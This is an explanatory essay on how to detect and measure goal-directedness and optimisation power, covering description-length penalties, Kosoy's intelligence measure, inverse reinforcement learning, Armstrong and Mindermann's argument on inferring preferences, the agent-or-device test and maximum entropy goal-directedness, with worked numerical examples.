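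These guarantees fail if descriptions don't show where they end. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) gives a case in which every string has a deficiency above 100 bits. One way to construct such a case is to pick a length at random from 2¹¹⁰ possible lengths and toss a fair coin that many times. A string of n tosses has an improbability of n + 110 bits, but copying it out takes only about n bits if the reader can see where the message stops. Every possible result looks suspicious because the length conveys 110 bits that aren't counted in the description.

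The same work also shows that, with a suitable version of description length, the probability that the deficiency ever exceeds m as the sequence grows is still at most 2^−m. The same limit therefore applies when an observer watches a coin toss by toss and stops at the most suspicious moment.

### Kosoy's measure of an agent's intelligence

Kosoy applies a similar penalty to whole agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she says that a theory of agents should let us identify which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a utility function in advance. Such a theory would also be useful for her plan, summarised in another writer's blog post, *PreDCA*, for an AI that assists its user by maximising the user's utility function. The AI must first work out what in the world is an agent and what each agent wants.

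Her definition starts from an agent's policy π. An observer proposes a utility function U and some prior beliefs ζ for the agent, and then considers every policy π′ that would do at least as well as π by that utility function and those beliefs. The agent has a goal-directed intelligence of at least g if, for some choice of U and ζ, every such π′ satisfies

C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g

where C is complexity in bits and D(ζ) measures how far the proposed beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple environments.

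Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as the agent's policy π has a complexity of 500 bits, the utility function has 120 and the beliefs have 80. Then g is 300. If the observer instead proposes the utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does, that function is about as complex as π, so g is about zero at most. Because π is always one of the policies π′, g can't exceed the complexity of π. A rock's policy of lying still is about as simple as a policy can be, so its g can't be much above zero under any utility function.

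The penalty for beliefs is necessary because strange beliefs can make behaviour look purposeful, just as a contrived goal can. Without it, an observer could claim that the rock stays still because it wants to fly but believes that the slightest movement would be disastrous.

A commenter objected that a tiny wrapper turns any policy into a utility function that rewards the agent if it has so far done what the policy would do. Every policy therefore has a utility function hardly more complex than itself. Kosoy replied that her definition rules out such functions because high intelligence requires a policy much more complex than the utility function that explains it.

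The length of a program is a poor measure of that complexity. "Find the best policy for U and follow it" is a short program, even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. By length alone, a perfect chess player is hardly more complex than the rules of chess. Kosoy therefore also counts the computing time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it. She uses the logarithm of the time, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing down n bits. She later found that a version that ignores time and memory can also work, because the standard prior is itself uncomputable.

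Penalising computation would help with the earlier objection about two machines with equal optimisation power, one that subtracts and one that solves logical formulas. If the formulas cannot be solved quickly, any policy that solves them needs a long computation and so incurs a larger penalty than a policy that subtracts.

Kosoy notes that, once the goal and beliefs are fixed, her g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies in place of outcomes and 2^−C as the baseline. Her definition therefore has the same form as net bits, but also subtracts a term for beliefs. Applying it requires the observer to know much more, because a policy covers what an agent would do in situations that never arise, and the visitor has only a machine that somebody built once.

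She also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy more or less determines what its goal is, meaning that a policy ideal for one acceptable utility function would do nearly as well on any other. She later said she thought her formal statement of this was false, though another version might hold. Her answer to Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore stronger on whether a system has a goal than on which goal it has.

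### The choice of language

"All heads" takes five bits to describe in the toy language because someone chose to put it on the list. A different list could include the patternless string instead of "all heads", and the two strings would then swap scores. The 2^−d bound holds for either list, as long as the observer chooses the list before seeing the tosses. An observer who chooses it afterwards can include whatever string came up, which amounts to naming the target after seeing the outcome.

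With general-purpose programming languages, the choice matters less. An interpreter written in one language can run any program written in another, so a string's shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter, whatever the string. Kosoy points out that no comparable limit applies to Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by its expected success across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. For some choices of language, she says, the agent with the highest possible score may keep taking the same action forever because it expects any other to lead to an inescapable hell. Changing the language alters her own measure by at most a constant.

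The constant may be large, though. An interpreter might take thousands of bits, and 30 coin tosses can't provide more than 30 bits of evidence, so the limit is useless for short outcomes. For a machine that beats the baseline by a million bits, a few thousand bits either way hardly matter. The visitor still has to count the length of the goal's description in a human language, which might be a page even if the aliens can express the goal in one word.

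There is also no general method for finding the shortest description. A short program might print the string if left running for long enough, and no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop. Any description observers find is at least as long as the shortest one, so this limit can only make them too cautious, by undercounting the net bits.

The first million binary digits of π look patternless to ordinary statistical tests, but a short program prints them. An observer who recognises π will give the digits nearly a million net bits, while one who doesn't will give them none. Nobody can generally rule out that a short program will be found for digits that look patternless. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, wrote in 1975 that "a given number cannot be proved to be random" (quoted in the online discussion *Demis Hassabis on Artificial Intelligence*).

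### Goals too complicated to detect

A method that penalises descriptions also misses some real agents. Suppose a spy lays 30 coins in a row to send a six-letter word, with five coins for each letter. The spy then encrypts the word by turning over some of the coins according to a secret random list that only the recipient shares. All 2³⁰ rows are equally likely after this, whatever the word was. For anyone without the list, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, as it was when all goals were equally likely, so no way of scoring the row could reveal that the spy placed every coin on purpose.

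The recipient can decrypt the row. If there are about 16,000 six-letter words, a random row has about a one in 65,000 chance of spelling one of them. The row is therefore worth 16 bits to the recipient, minus the small number of bits needed for the description "spells a word".

An agent can escape detection without trying to hide. The 2^−d bound on false alarms holds whatever aliens want, because it concerns only the baseline. How many agents the method misses depends on how often they have goals that the observer can describe briefly, which the proof does not address. An alien sculptor might carve a boulder to match an irregular shape that has no short description. The result would rank extremely high by the sculptor's own preferences, but a visitor would walk past it. If there were a second boulder with exactly the same bumps, the visitor ought to stop, because one description of the shape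 would cover both boulders.

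## Epistemic profit from inferring the goal

If the visitor found a third and a fourth boulder of the same shape, the description would cover those as well and save more bits with each one. An observer who knows nothing about a mind's goal beforehand can use repetition in the same way. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky treats evidence as a budget, which the observer spends on the hypothesis that there is an optimiser, on working out its goal, and on working out its power. The observer has to infer the goal before the power, because the power depends on the goal. These conclusions should then explain or, better, predict the rest of the evidence. If the accuracy gained exceeds the evidence spent, the observer has made an "epistemic profit". In his post about the alien machine, Yudkowsky calls this "epistemological profit".

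If aliens make cheesecakes in many places and at many times, he expects an observer to conclude that they like cheesecake, not that the cheesecakes are a coincidence. The observer needs the first few cheesecakes to reach that conclusion, but can then use it to predict what will be in the next alien kitchen.

Yudkowsky compares this to minimum message length, a method that the computer scientist Chris Wallace devised for choosing between statistical models. Imagine that someone who has seen the data must send them to someone who hasn't. The message starts by stating a hypothesis and then gives the data in a code based on that hypothesis, with short codewords for outcomes that the hypothesis makes likely. An outcome with probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so the length of the whole message is

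L(H) − log₂ P(data | H)

where L(H) is the description length of the hypothesis H. A hypothesis pays if the message is shorter with it than without it.

### A token on sixteen squares

Suppose something moves a token to one of the 16 squares of a board every night, and an observer writes down its position every morning. After 20 days, the token has been on square 7 on 18 mornings. If every square is equally likely every night, each position takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to report, and the whole record takes 80 bits.

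The alternative is that something aims for square 7 and gets the token there nine times out of ten. Supposing that anything of this kind exists takes 10 bits, which amounts to a prior probability of about one in a thousand. Naming the square takes another 4 bits, and stating the reliability takes 3 if the observer picks it from a list of eight values fixed beforehand.

The record now takes far fewer bits to report. Square 7 has probability 0.9, so reporting a morning there takes 0.15 bits. The other 15 squares share the remaining 0.1, so each has probability 1/150, and reporting a morning on any of them takes 7.2 bits.

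| Part of the message | Chance | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An optimiser exists | 0 | 10 |
| It aims for square 7 | 0 | 4 |
| It succeeds nine times in ten | 0 | 3 |
| 18 mornings on square 7 | 72 | 2.7 |
| 2 mornings elsewhere | 8 | 14.5 |
| Total, in bits | 80 | 34.2 |

The profit is about 46 bits, which means the goal hypothesis ends up about 60 trillion to one ahead of chance, despite starting a thousand to one behind. This compares it only with an even chance, and a rule that the token always ends up there might do as well without involving a goal.

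The goal hypothesis takes 17 bits to specify. On this record, it saves an average of 3.1 bits a day, so at that rate it breaks even on the sixth day. The exact day depends on when the misses come. The observer has a net saving on the fifth day if there are no misses at the start, and on the seventh if there is one early miss. An observer who put the odds against any such optimiser at a trillion to one would need 40 bits for its existence instead of 10, and would take about 15 days to break even.

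The observer also has to be right about the optimiser's power. If the observer says that the optimiser succeeds 99 times in 100, the record takes 21.4 bits instead of 17.2, because the two misses are so improbable under that claim. If the observer says that it never fails, a single miss refutes the hypothesis. Understating its reliability also lengthens the record, which takes 27.8 bits if the claimed reliability is one half.

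The method also works when the list of possible goals is infinite instead of limited to sixteen. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a way of numbering infinitely many hypotheses so that naming number k takes 2 log₂ k + 1 bits. Naming the thousandth goal on such a list would take about 21 bits instead of 4. Since the number of bits needed to name a goal is fixed and the savings grow with every observation, the observer of the token would make up the difference in five or six more days.

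### Fitting the past and predicting the future

An observer could also claim that the optimiser wanted exactly the sequence of 20 squares that occurred. As with the patternless string of coin tosses, specifying the target would take as much information as it saved. The claim also wouldn't help predict where the token will be on day 21.

Yudkowsky prefers evidence that the observer predicted to evidence explained afterwards. If the observer has counted every bit correctly, this preference is unnecessary, because the message has the same length whether the hypothesis came before the data or after. But people miscount. An observer might try "the warmest square", "the square nearest the door" and thirty other descriptions before one fits, then count only the bits in that one. An observer who writes down a prediction beforehand can't adjust it to fit the result.

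A simple safeguard is to learn the goal from one part of the record and test it on another. Suppose that one of the two misses came in the first ten days and the other in the last ten. The observer looks only at the first half, settles on square 7 and a reliability of 0.9, then tests them on the second half. Describing those ten days takes 40 bits under chance and 8.6 under the goal hypothesis, which is 31.4 fewer. The observer deducts nothing for the square or the reliability, because both were fixed before the test data were seen. Subtracting 10 bits for existence leaves a profit of 21.4 bits.

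That is less than half the original profit, because the observer used the first ten days only to choose the hypothesis, not as evidence for it. But this method doesn't require agreement on how many bits it takes to describe a square. If the token had been moving at random, the claim that it aims for a particular square with a reliability of 0.9 would have lost about 28 bits, on average, over ten new days.

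Another method wastes less. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) describes prequential coding, in which the observer predicts each observation from the earlier ones alone. If q_t is the probability that the observer gives on day t to what then happens, the total cost is

−Σ log₂ q_t

so every day serves first as a test and then as a lesson.

Suppose the observer of the token starts by treating all squares as equally likely to be the favourite, and all reliabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule. Encoding the token's position on the first morning takes 4 bits, as it would under chance. If the token is on the same square the next morning, that takes 1.5 bits, because the observer gave it a probability of 0.36. A third morning there takes 0.5 bits. The full record takes 23.8 bits, slightly less than the 24.2 that the earlier message needed for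 the square, the reliability and the data. After subtracting the bits for existence, the profit is again about 46 bits, although the observer never named a goal.

The visitor to the alien planet has only one machine and no series of mornings to observe. The visitor could still open half of the machine, guess what its makers were trying to achieve, and use that guess to predict what is in the other half.

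### Many rewards for one behaviour

After 20 days, the observer has a good idea of where the token will be but may not know what the mover wants. The mover may like square 7 because it is the warmest, because it is the farthest from the window, or because of its number. As long as nobody moves the board or the heater, these goals lead to the same predictions.

Researchers in machine learning study this problem as inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment where each action leads, with some probability, to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and the agent looks for a policy that maximises its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and tries to recover the reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that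 the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If so, inferring a reward function should improve predictions of the agent's behaviour enough to justify the added complexity of the hypothesis.

Inferring a goal from behaviour is difficult because too many goals fit the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found many, even when the observer knows the whole policy. They suggested choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones.

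Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give three reasons why an agent's behaviour leaves its reward ambiguous. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. And two meaningfully different rewards may still make the same behaviour optimal in the environment the observer sees.

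Requiring epistemic profit rules out the constant reward as an explanation. A mover that is indifferent between squares could put the token on square 7, but its reward makes that square no likelier than any other. If it chooses at random, the record again takes 80 bits to encode, and the extra bits used to describe the hypothesis are wasted. Doubling a reward is harmless because it doesn't change the preference ordering. The serious ambiguity is between rewards that express different preferences but lead to the same predictions.

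For one common model, there is an exact formula for all of these rewards. In the model, the agent usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rewards that fit a policy, leaving out the dependence on time, as

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, E is the average over the possible next states, and γ is the weight on future reward. The function ν can give any number at all to each state. If γ is 1, choosing a different ν is like paying the mover five points whenever the token enters a square and taking them back when it leaves. The reward function is different, but the mover has no reason to change what it does.

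Watching for longer doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses the ambiguity that remains even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) says that researchers commonly respond by adding assumptions until only one reward fits. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir instead computed a probability for each possible reward from prior knowledge and the agent's actions. Their approach is closest to the visitor's because it starts from a goal prior and need not end with a single goal.

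Observing the agent in a different environment can help identify its goal. If somebody moves the heater and the token follows it, the agent moving the token probably wasn't interested in the number seven. If an agent always acts optimally, observing it in a wide enough range of environments can determine its reward, except for the choice of zero and unit.

### Goals and mistakes

All this assumes that the agent is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and stupidity. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so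 further observation would add no information.

Their first result is that an observer cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone without assuming something about the planner. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always follow the policy.

The obvious assumption is simplicity, or Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit any policy:

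| Planner | Reward | What this would mean for the token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the policy whatever the reward is | Zero for everything | The mover wants nothing and has a fixed routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy says, otherwise 0 | The mover wants only to follow its routine |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy says, otherwise 0 | The mover hates its routine and always does what it hates most |

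The absurd pairs are simple because a few lines of code can build any of them from the policy. A sensible pair can't be much simpler than the policy, because a short program can produce the policy by applying the pair's planner to its reward. The absurd pairs are therefore within a small number of bits of the minimum complexity.

Reversing a sensible pair produces a more troubling rival. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R). Here the agent has the opposite reward, and the planner treats every reward as if it were its opposite. Someone who likes chocolate and is good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who hates chocolate and is disastrously bad at avoiding it. The reversed pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

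The last step in the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the pair most of us would accept as a description of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full description of that bias would have to include how strong it is in each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. If the conjecture is right, an observer who goes by simplicity alone would prefer an absurd pair to the sensible one.

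A different measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the planner that ignores its reward, because it runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but a combination of two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest, could still meet the requirement. Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness excludes the reversed pair, but only because it assumes that an agent performs well according to its own goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about what other people want.

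They illustrate the difficulty with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want to win money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his manner that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but both explain the call.

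Looking inside Alice's head might settle the matter. One procedure would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half. The observer would still have to establish that one part of her brain represents the cards and another represents Bob's confidence. In practice, we could also find out by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but that would rely on many assumptions we had already made about people.

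### Replies to Armstrong and Mindermann

A critic on LessWrong objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the world by combining laws with initial conditions, and this combination has absurd versions too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law stating that the whole of history happens, or they could be the whole of history, with laws that do nothing. Yet most people still think simplicity is a good guide in physics.

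Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that splitting the policy into a planner and a reward is a further step. The critic replied that physicists need the split as well, because we do not believe that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have changed nothing, as would follow if the only law were that history happens as it did.

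Another commenter made what seems the best distinction between the two cases. The laws of physics turn each moment into the next, so a single history contains an enormous number of examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. An agent's planner has only one reward to work on, and the observer never sees that reward directly. An observer who saw the token's mover aim for square 7 one week and square 12 the next could learn a good deal about its planner, but only by knowing what the mover had been told to aim for each week and assuming that it was trying to follow those instructions.

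The critic's other objection is stronger. The arguments for the conjecture show that a sensible description of a human is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest program for human behaviour. That program might use the person's real goals and biases to generate the behaviour. The absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each has to contain the whole policy. Armstrong replied that a sensible pair specifies both the behaviour and a complicated account of which parts of it are mistakes. Unless there is a simple way to derive that account from the behaviour, the pair must contain extra information. Nobody has found such a way, which is some evidence for the conjecture but far from a proof.

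The reversed pair remains possible either way. The critic said that physics has this problem too, since anyone can add two cancelling minus signs to a theory. That hardly matters in physics, because we want the predictions and they stay the same. But someone who wants to know an agent's goal uses the reward separately from the planner, so the reward's sign matters a great deal. Simplicity might slightly favour the sensible version. If the extra minus signs add three bits to the description, the odds are eight to one in its favour, but watching the agent for longer won't change them, because both versions predict the same behaviour.

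Another reply was that we can learn what people want from what they say as well as from what they do. Someone may say that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Armstrong pointed out that speaking is itself an action, so the observer has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. If the token's mover left a note that read "I like square 7", the observer would need to assume that the mover tends to write what it means.

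Such assumptions may be reasonable. An observer might well think that agents which reliably bring about what they hate are rare, perhaps because natural selection would have removed them. But this belief about how planners come to exist doesn't come from the token's record.

None of these rival pairs reduces the 46-bit profit. Suppose the observer finds four explanations of the token equally plausible: the sensible one, its reverse, the mover with no wants, and the mover that wants only to follow its routine. All four put the token on square 7 with probability 0.9, so each shortens the record by the same amount. Specifying which one is true takes another two bits and doesn't shorten the record any further, so an observer who wants only to predict the token should leave those bits out of the message. Even the mover with no wants is an optimiser in the broad sense that includes thermostats,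 because it reliably brings about one particular outcome out of 16.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that identifying a unique reward is often unnecessary, because every plausible candidate may lead to the same result in a given application. That holds for predicting the token and for judging whether anything is steering it. It doesn't hold for someone who wants to help the mover, because they would clear square 7 if the mover likes having the token there and block it if the mover hates it.

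## Comparing a goal-based description with a mechanical one

A coin that lands heads 30 times in a row is almost certainly not fair, but it may have heads on both sides. A mind that wanted heads and controlled every toss would produce the same record. Both hypotheses give the run a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more heads would not change it.

The token on the sixteen squares raises the same difficulty. The optimiser hypothesis saved about 46 bits compared with chance, but a dent at square 7 that catches the token nine nights in ten would explain the record equally well. The square, the reliability and the record take as many bits to state for the dent as for the optimiser, so the two hypotheses differ only in their prior probability. If one board in 32 has such a dent, the dent hypothesis takes 5 bits to state, compared with 10 for the optimiser. The dent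 therefore remains 32 times as probable as the optimiser, however many nights the token returns to square 7.

An observer who predicts better than chance has found a regularity. To justify talking about a goal, the observer must also predict better than someone who describes the same regularity as a mechanism, after both are penalised for the length of their descriptions.

### The intentional stance

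The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated both kinds of description as strategies for prediction. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. An observer who takes the design stance predicts that it will do what its designer meant it to do, as most of us do with an alarm clock. An observer who takes the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those desires if the beliefs are true. On Dennett's view, an observer may attribute goals to a thing to the extent that doing so helps predict it.

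*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples: a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the setting, turn on the heating", is about as long as the goal-based one, "keep the room close to the setting".

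The game-playing computer in this comparison is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the current position, much as a thermostat reacts to the temperature. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the goal-based description, "it wants to win at go", takes a few words.

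Predicting moves from the short description takes more work, though. Somebody with the list of numbers could calculate the network's next move, but an observer who knows only the goal has to find good moves unaided, and a weak player will do that badly. Yudkowsky, for example, could predict that Kasparov would win but not which moves he would play.

### The agent-or-device test

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs and returns outputs, one step at a time. A device is a rule that gives the probability of each output from what has happened so far. An agent is a goal together with a way of pursuing it. The observer assigns a weight to every device on a list and averages the probabilities that these devices give to the observed outputs:

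M_d = Σ w_d × P(outputs | inputs, device d)

M_g is the same kind of average over agents with different goals. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

An average of this kind already includes the penalty for specifying a hypothesis. If one device has a weight of 1/1024, the average is at least 1/1024 of the probability that device assigns to the record, so the observer loses at most 10 bits by not knowing which device to pick.

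Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices see only what is in the next cell (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of a certain colour) and remember only their last move. That makes 24 possible situations. A device always makes the same one of four moves in each situation, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, different devices. The observer learns the rule from the record, starting with a probability of 1/4 for every move. After the triangle first makes a move in a given situation, the observer gives that move a probability of 2/5 the next time the situation arises. If the triangle repeats the move, the probability rises to 1/2 for the time after that.

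An agent in this test wants to reach one of the four balloons. It makes one of the best available moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The observer doesn't know ε and treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps and makes the only best move for the red balloon every time. Averaged over ε, an agent that wants the red balloon does this with probability 1/21. Since the agent could want any of the four balloons, the agent hypothesis as a whole gives these 20 moves a probability of at least 1/84. Choosing moves at random would produce them about once in a trillion attempts.

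The results below are negative log-likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the moves under each hypothesis. Lower is better, and a difference of one unit is about 1.44 bits. The odds are calculated from these differences.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
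| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

The clumsy journey is stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon in the clumsy journey was difficult to reach, which made up for the wasted steps. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 91.5 on the same 66 steps, so even a bad route is much easier to predict if the observer guesses that the triangle is heading for the balloon.

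The same comparison shows a weakness of the test in the last row, where guessing would score 138.6 on 100 random moves, better than either hypothesis. The test still gives a 92% probability of a device, because it allows only two answers. If "it moves at random" were a third option with the same starting probability, it would come out about 20 times as probable as a device. A verdict of "device" can therefore mean that a mechanical rule fits well, or only that it fits slightly less badly than a goal.

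The test also allowed only four goals, and avoiding walls was not one of them. In another run the triangle moved along the walls, turning whenever it faced one, and the device hypothesis won easily, by 20.1 to 45.6 (the probabilities printed beside these scores imply a smaller gap, but still a clear one). The test could not have concluded that the triangle wanted to avoid walls, even though its behaviour could be described that way.

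The effect of the list is clearest when the triangle changes goals. In one run it heads for the magenta balloon, then turns round before getting there and goes to the green one. If agents must keep the same goal throughout, the agent hypothesis scores 92.1 and the device hypothesis wins with a lower score of 64.5. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to switch goals, with a probability of switching that falls as the run goes on. For the same moves, the agent hypothesis now scores 30.3 and wins by hundreds of trillions to one. Each switch adds several units to its score, so an agent that changed its goal at every step would soon stop looking like an agent. This penalty quantifies Yudkowsky's requirement that the aliens' goals not change at random from one moment to the next.

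If the visitor applied the test to the alien machine, it would probably count as a device, since spinning gears are close to a textbook case of running in circles. That wouldn't be evidence against its having makers. The way the makers chose and arranged the parts might be easier to explain by a goal, but the visitor sees only the result. The rival mechanical description is of a geological process that could have put those parts together.

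### When any goal and any mechanism is allowed

The restricted lists make the test decisive. Orseau and colleagues also describe a version in which the devices are all possible computer programs, weighted so that shorter programs are more likely. These devices include programs that contain a goal and work out how to achieve it. If the planning part of such a program takes 1,000 bits, the agent hypothesis can never get more than about 1,000 bits ahead of the device hypothesis, however long the observer watches.

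They consider penalising devices for computing time as well as length. This creates the opposite problem, because the agent hypothesis's planning time isn't counted, so almost any system might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting twice the usual number of bits for a goal's description, which seems rather arbitrary.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how permissive the agent hypothesis can be. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist attributes to the system a goal and a set of beliefs, possibly false, about its surroundings. The goal is for an event, called success, to happen at least once, and the system is assumed to maximise the probability of this. An attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour is optimal given that goal and those beliefs.

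Every deterministic behaviour is the only best behaviour under some permissible attribution, such as one in which the system believes it will lose any chance of success if it ever departs from what it actually does. The example of the rock that wants to fly used a belief of this kind. Randomised behaviour can't be the only best behaviour, because whenever it is best, the deterministic behaviours it mixes are equally good. It still has permissible attributions, such as one in which nothing the system does makes any difference.

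In the formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether anybody can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. Their theorem doesn't refute the test, because the contrived attribution has to contain the system's whole behaviour, so an observer who penalises complex descriptions would penalise it about as much as a device. But the theorem does mean that the device hypothesis can't gain a large advantage either, once the list of goals is unrestricted. For a deterministic system, the odds then stay within limits in both directions, apart from a small penalty for allowing the agent to make mistakes. Those limits depend on the description language. If the language has planning built in as a single command, turning an agent into a device adds almost no complexity, so the agent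 hypothesis can gain almost no advantage.

McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework provides no way to judge one attribution better or more natural than another, and suspect that the limits on what real agents can compute could provide one. Their main positive result is about consistency over time. If a set of beliefs is permissible now, an updated version should be permissible after the system receives new inputs. They prove that this holds, but with an update rule that differs from ordinary Bayesian updating.

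Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether its first attempt worked. There is a 90% chance that it did, in which case action A would succeed again. If the first attempt failed, only action B will succeed. The agent should choose B, since a second success is worth nothing to it. A theorist who attributed ordinary beliefs to the agent would expect it to choose A, which has a 90% chance of succeeding now. To explain the choice of B, the theorist must update the attributed beliefs as if the agent had also learned that it had not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. Because the agent acts as though it had failed even when it expects to have succeeded, anybody who uses behaviour to infer an agent's beliefs and goals separately could be misled.

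### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, Matt MacDermott and his colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require a list of devices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better an observer can predict a system by supposing it has a goal than by guessing at random. The observer needs a model of how an imperfect agent with that goal would behave. For each average level of success an agent could achieve, MacDermott and his colleagues take the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the observer assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its competence.

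For a single decision, this policy chooses an action with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

where β measures how rational the agent is. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For a choice among n actions, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(action) − log(1/n)]

where π_β is the model's prediction and E is the average over what the system really does. With several decisions, the observer adds up the differences.

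The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best value of β is the natural logarithm of 2, which makes the model predict a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 1/2), or 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's move is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so its MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit.

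A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. This mouse is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity. An unsigned score also fits the aim of measuring how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. MEG therefore avoids the rescaling problem that affected the attempts to define optimisation power in terms of utilities.

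A clockwork mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time. No positive or negative β predicts its behaviour better than guessing, so its MEG for cheese is zero. If the observer instead asks about the mouse's final position, it scores the full 0.69 for "wanting" to be on the right. The choice of variable therefore serves much of the same purpose as the list of devices in the other test, but not all of it. A toy with a light sensor wired to its wheels so that it always turned towards the cheese would score the same 0.69 for cheese as a hungry animal. It would be a borderline case, like the thermostat, because a mechanical description of it is just as short as a goal-based one.

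Often the observer doesn't know which goal to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues choose a class of possible utility functions and take the highest MEG that any of them gives. If all that matters to the mouse is whether it gets the cheese, there are effectively only three to try: it prefers cheese, it prefers no cheese, or it doesn't care. For larger problems, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust both the network and β in small steps to improve the predictions. This search can get stuck before it finds the best goal, so the MEG it finds is only a lower bound on the highest MEG in the class.

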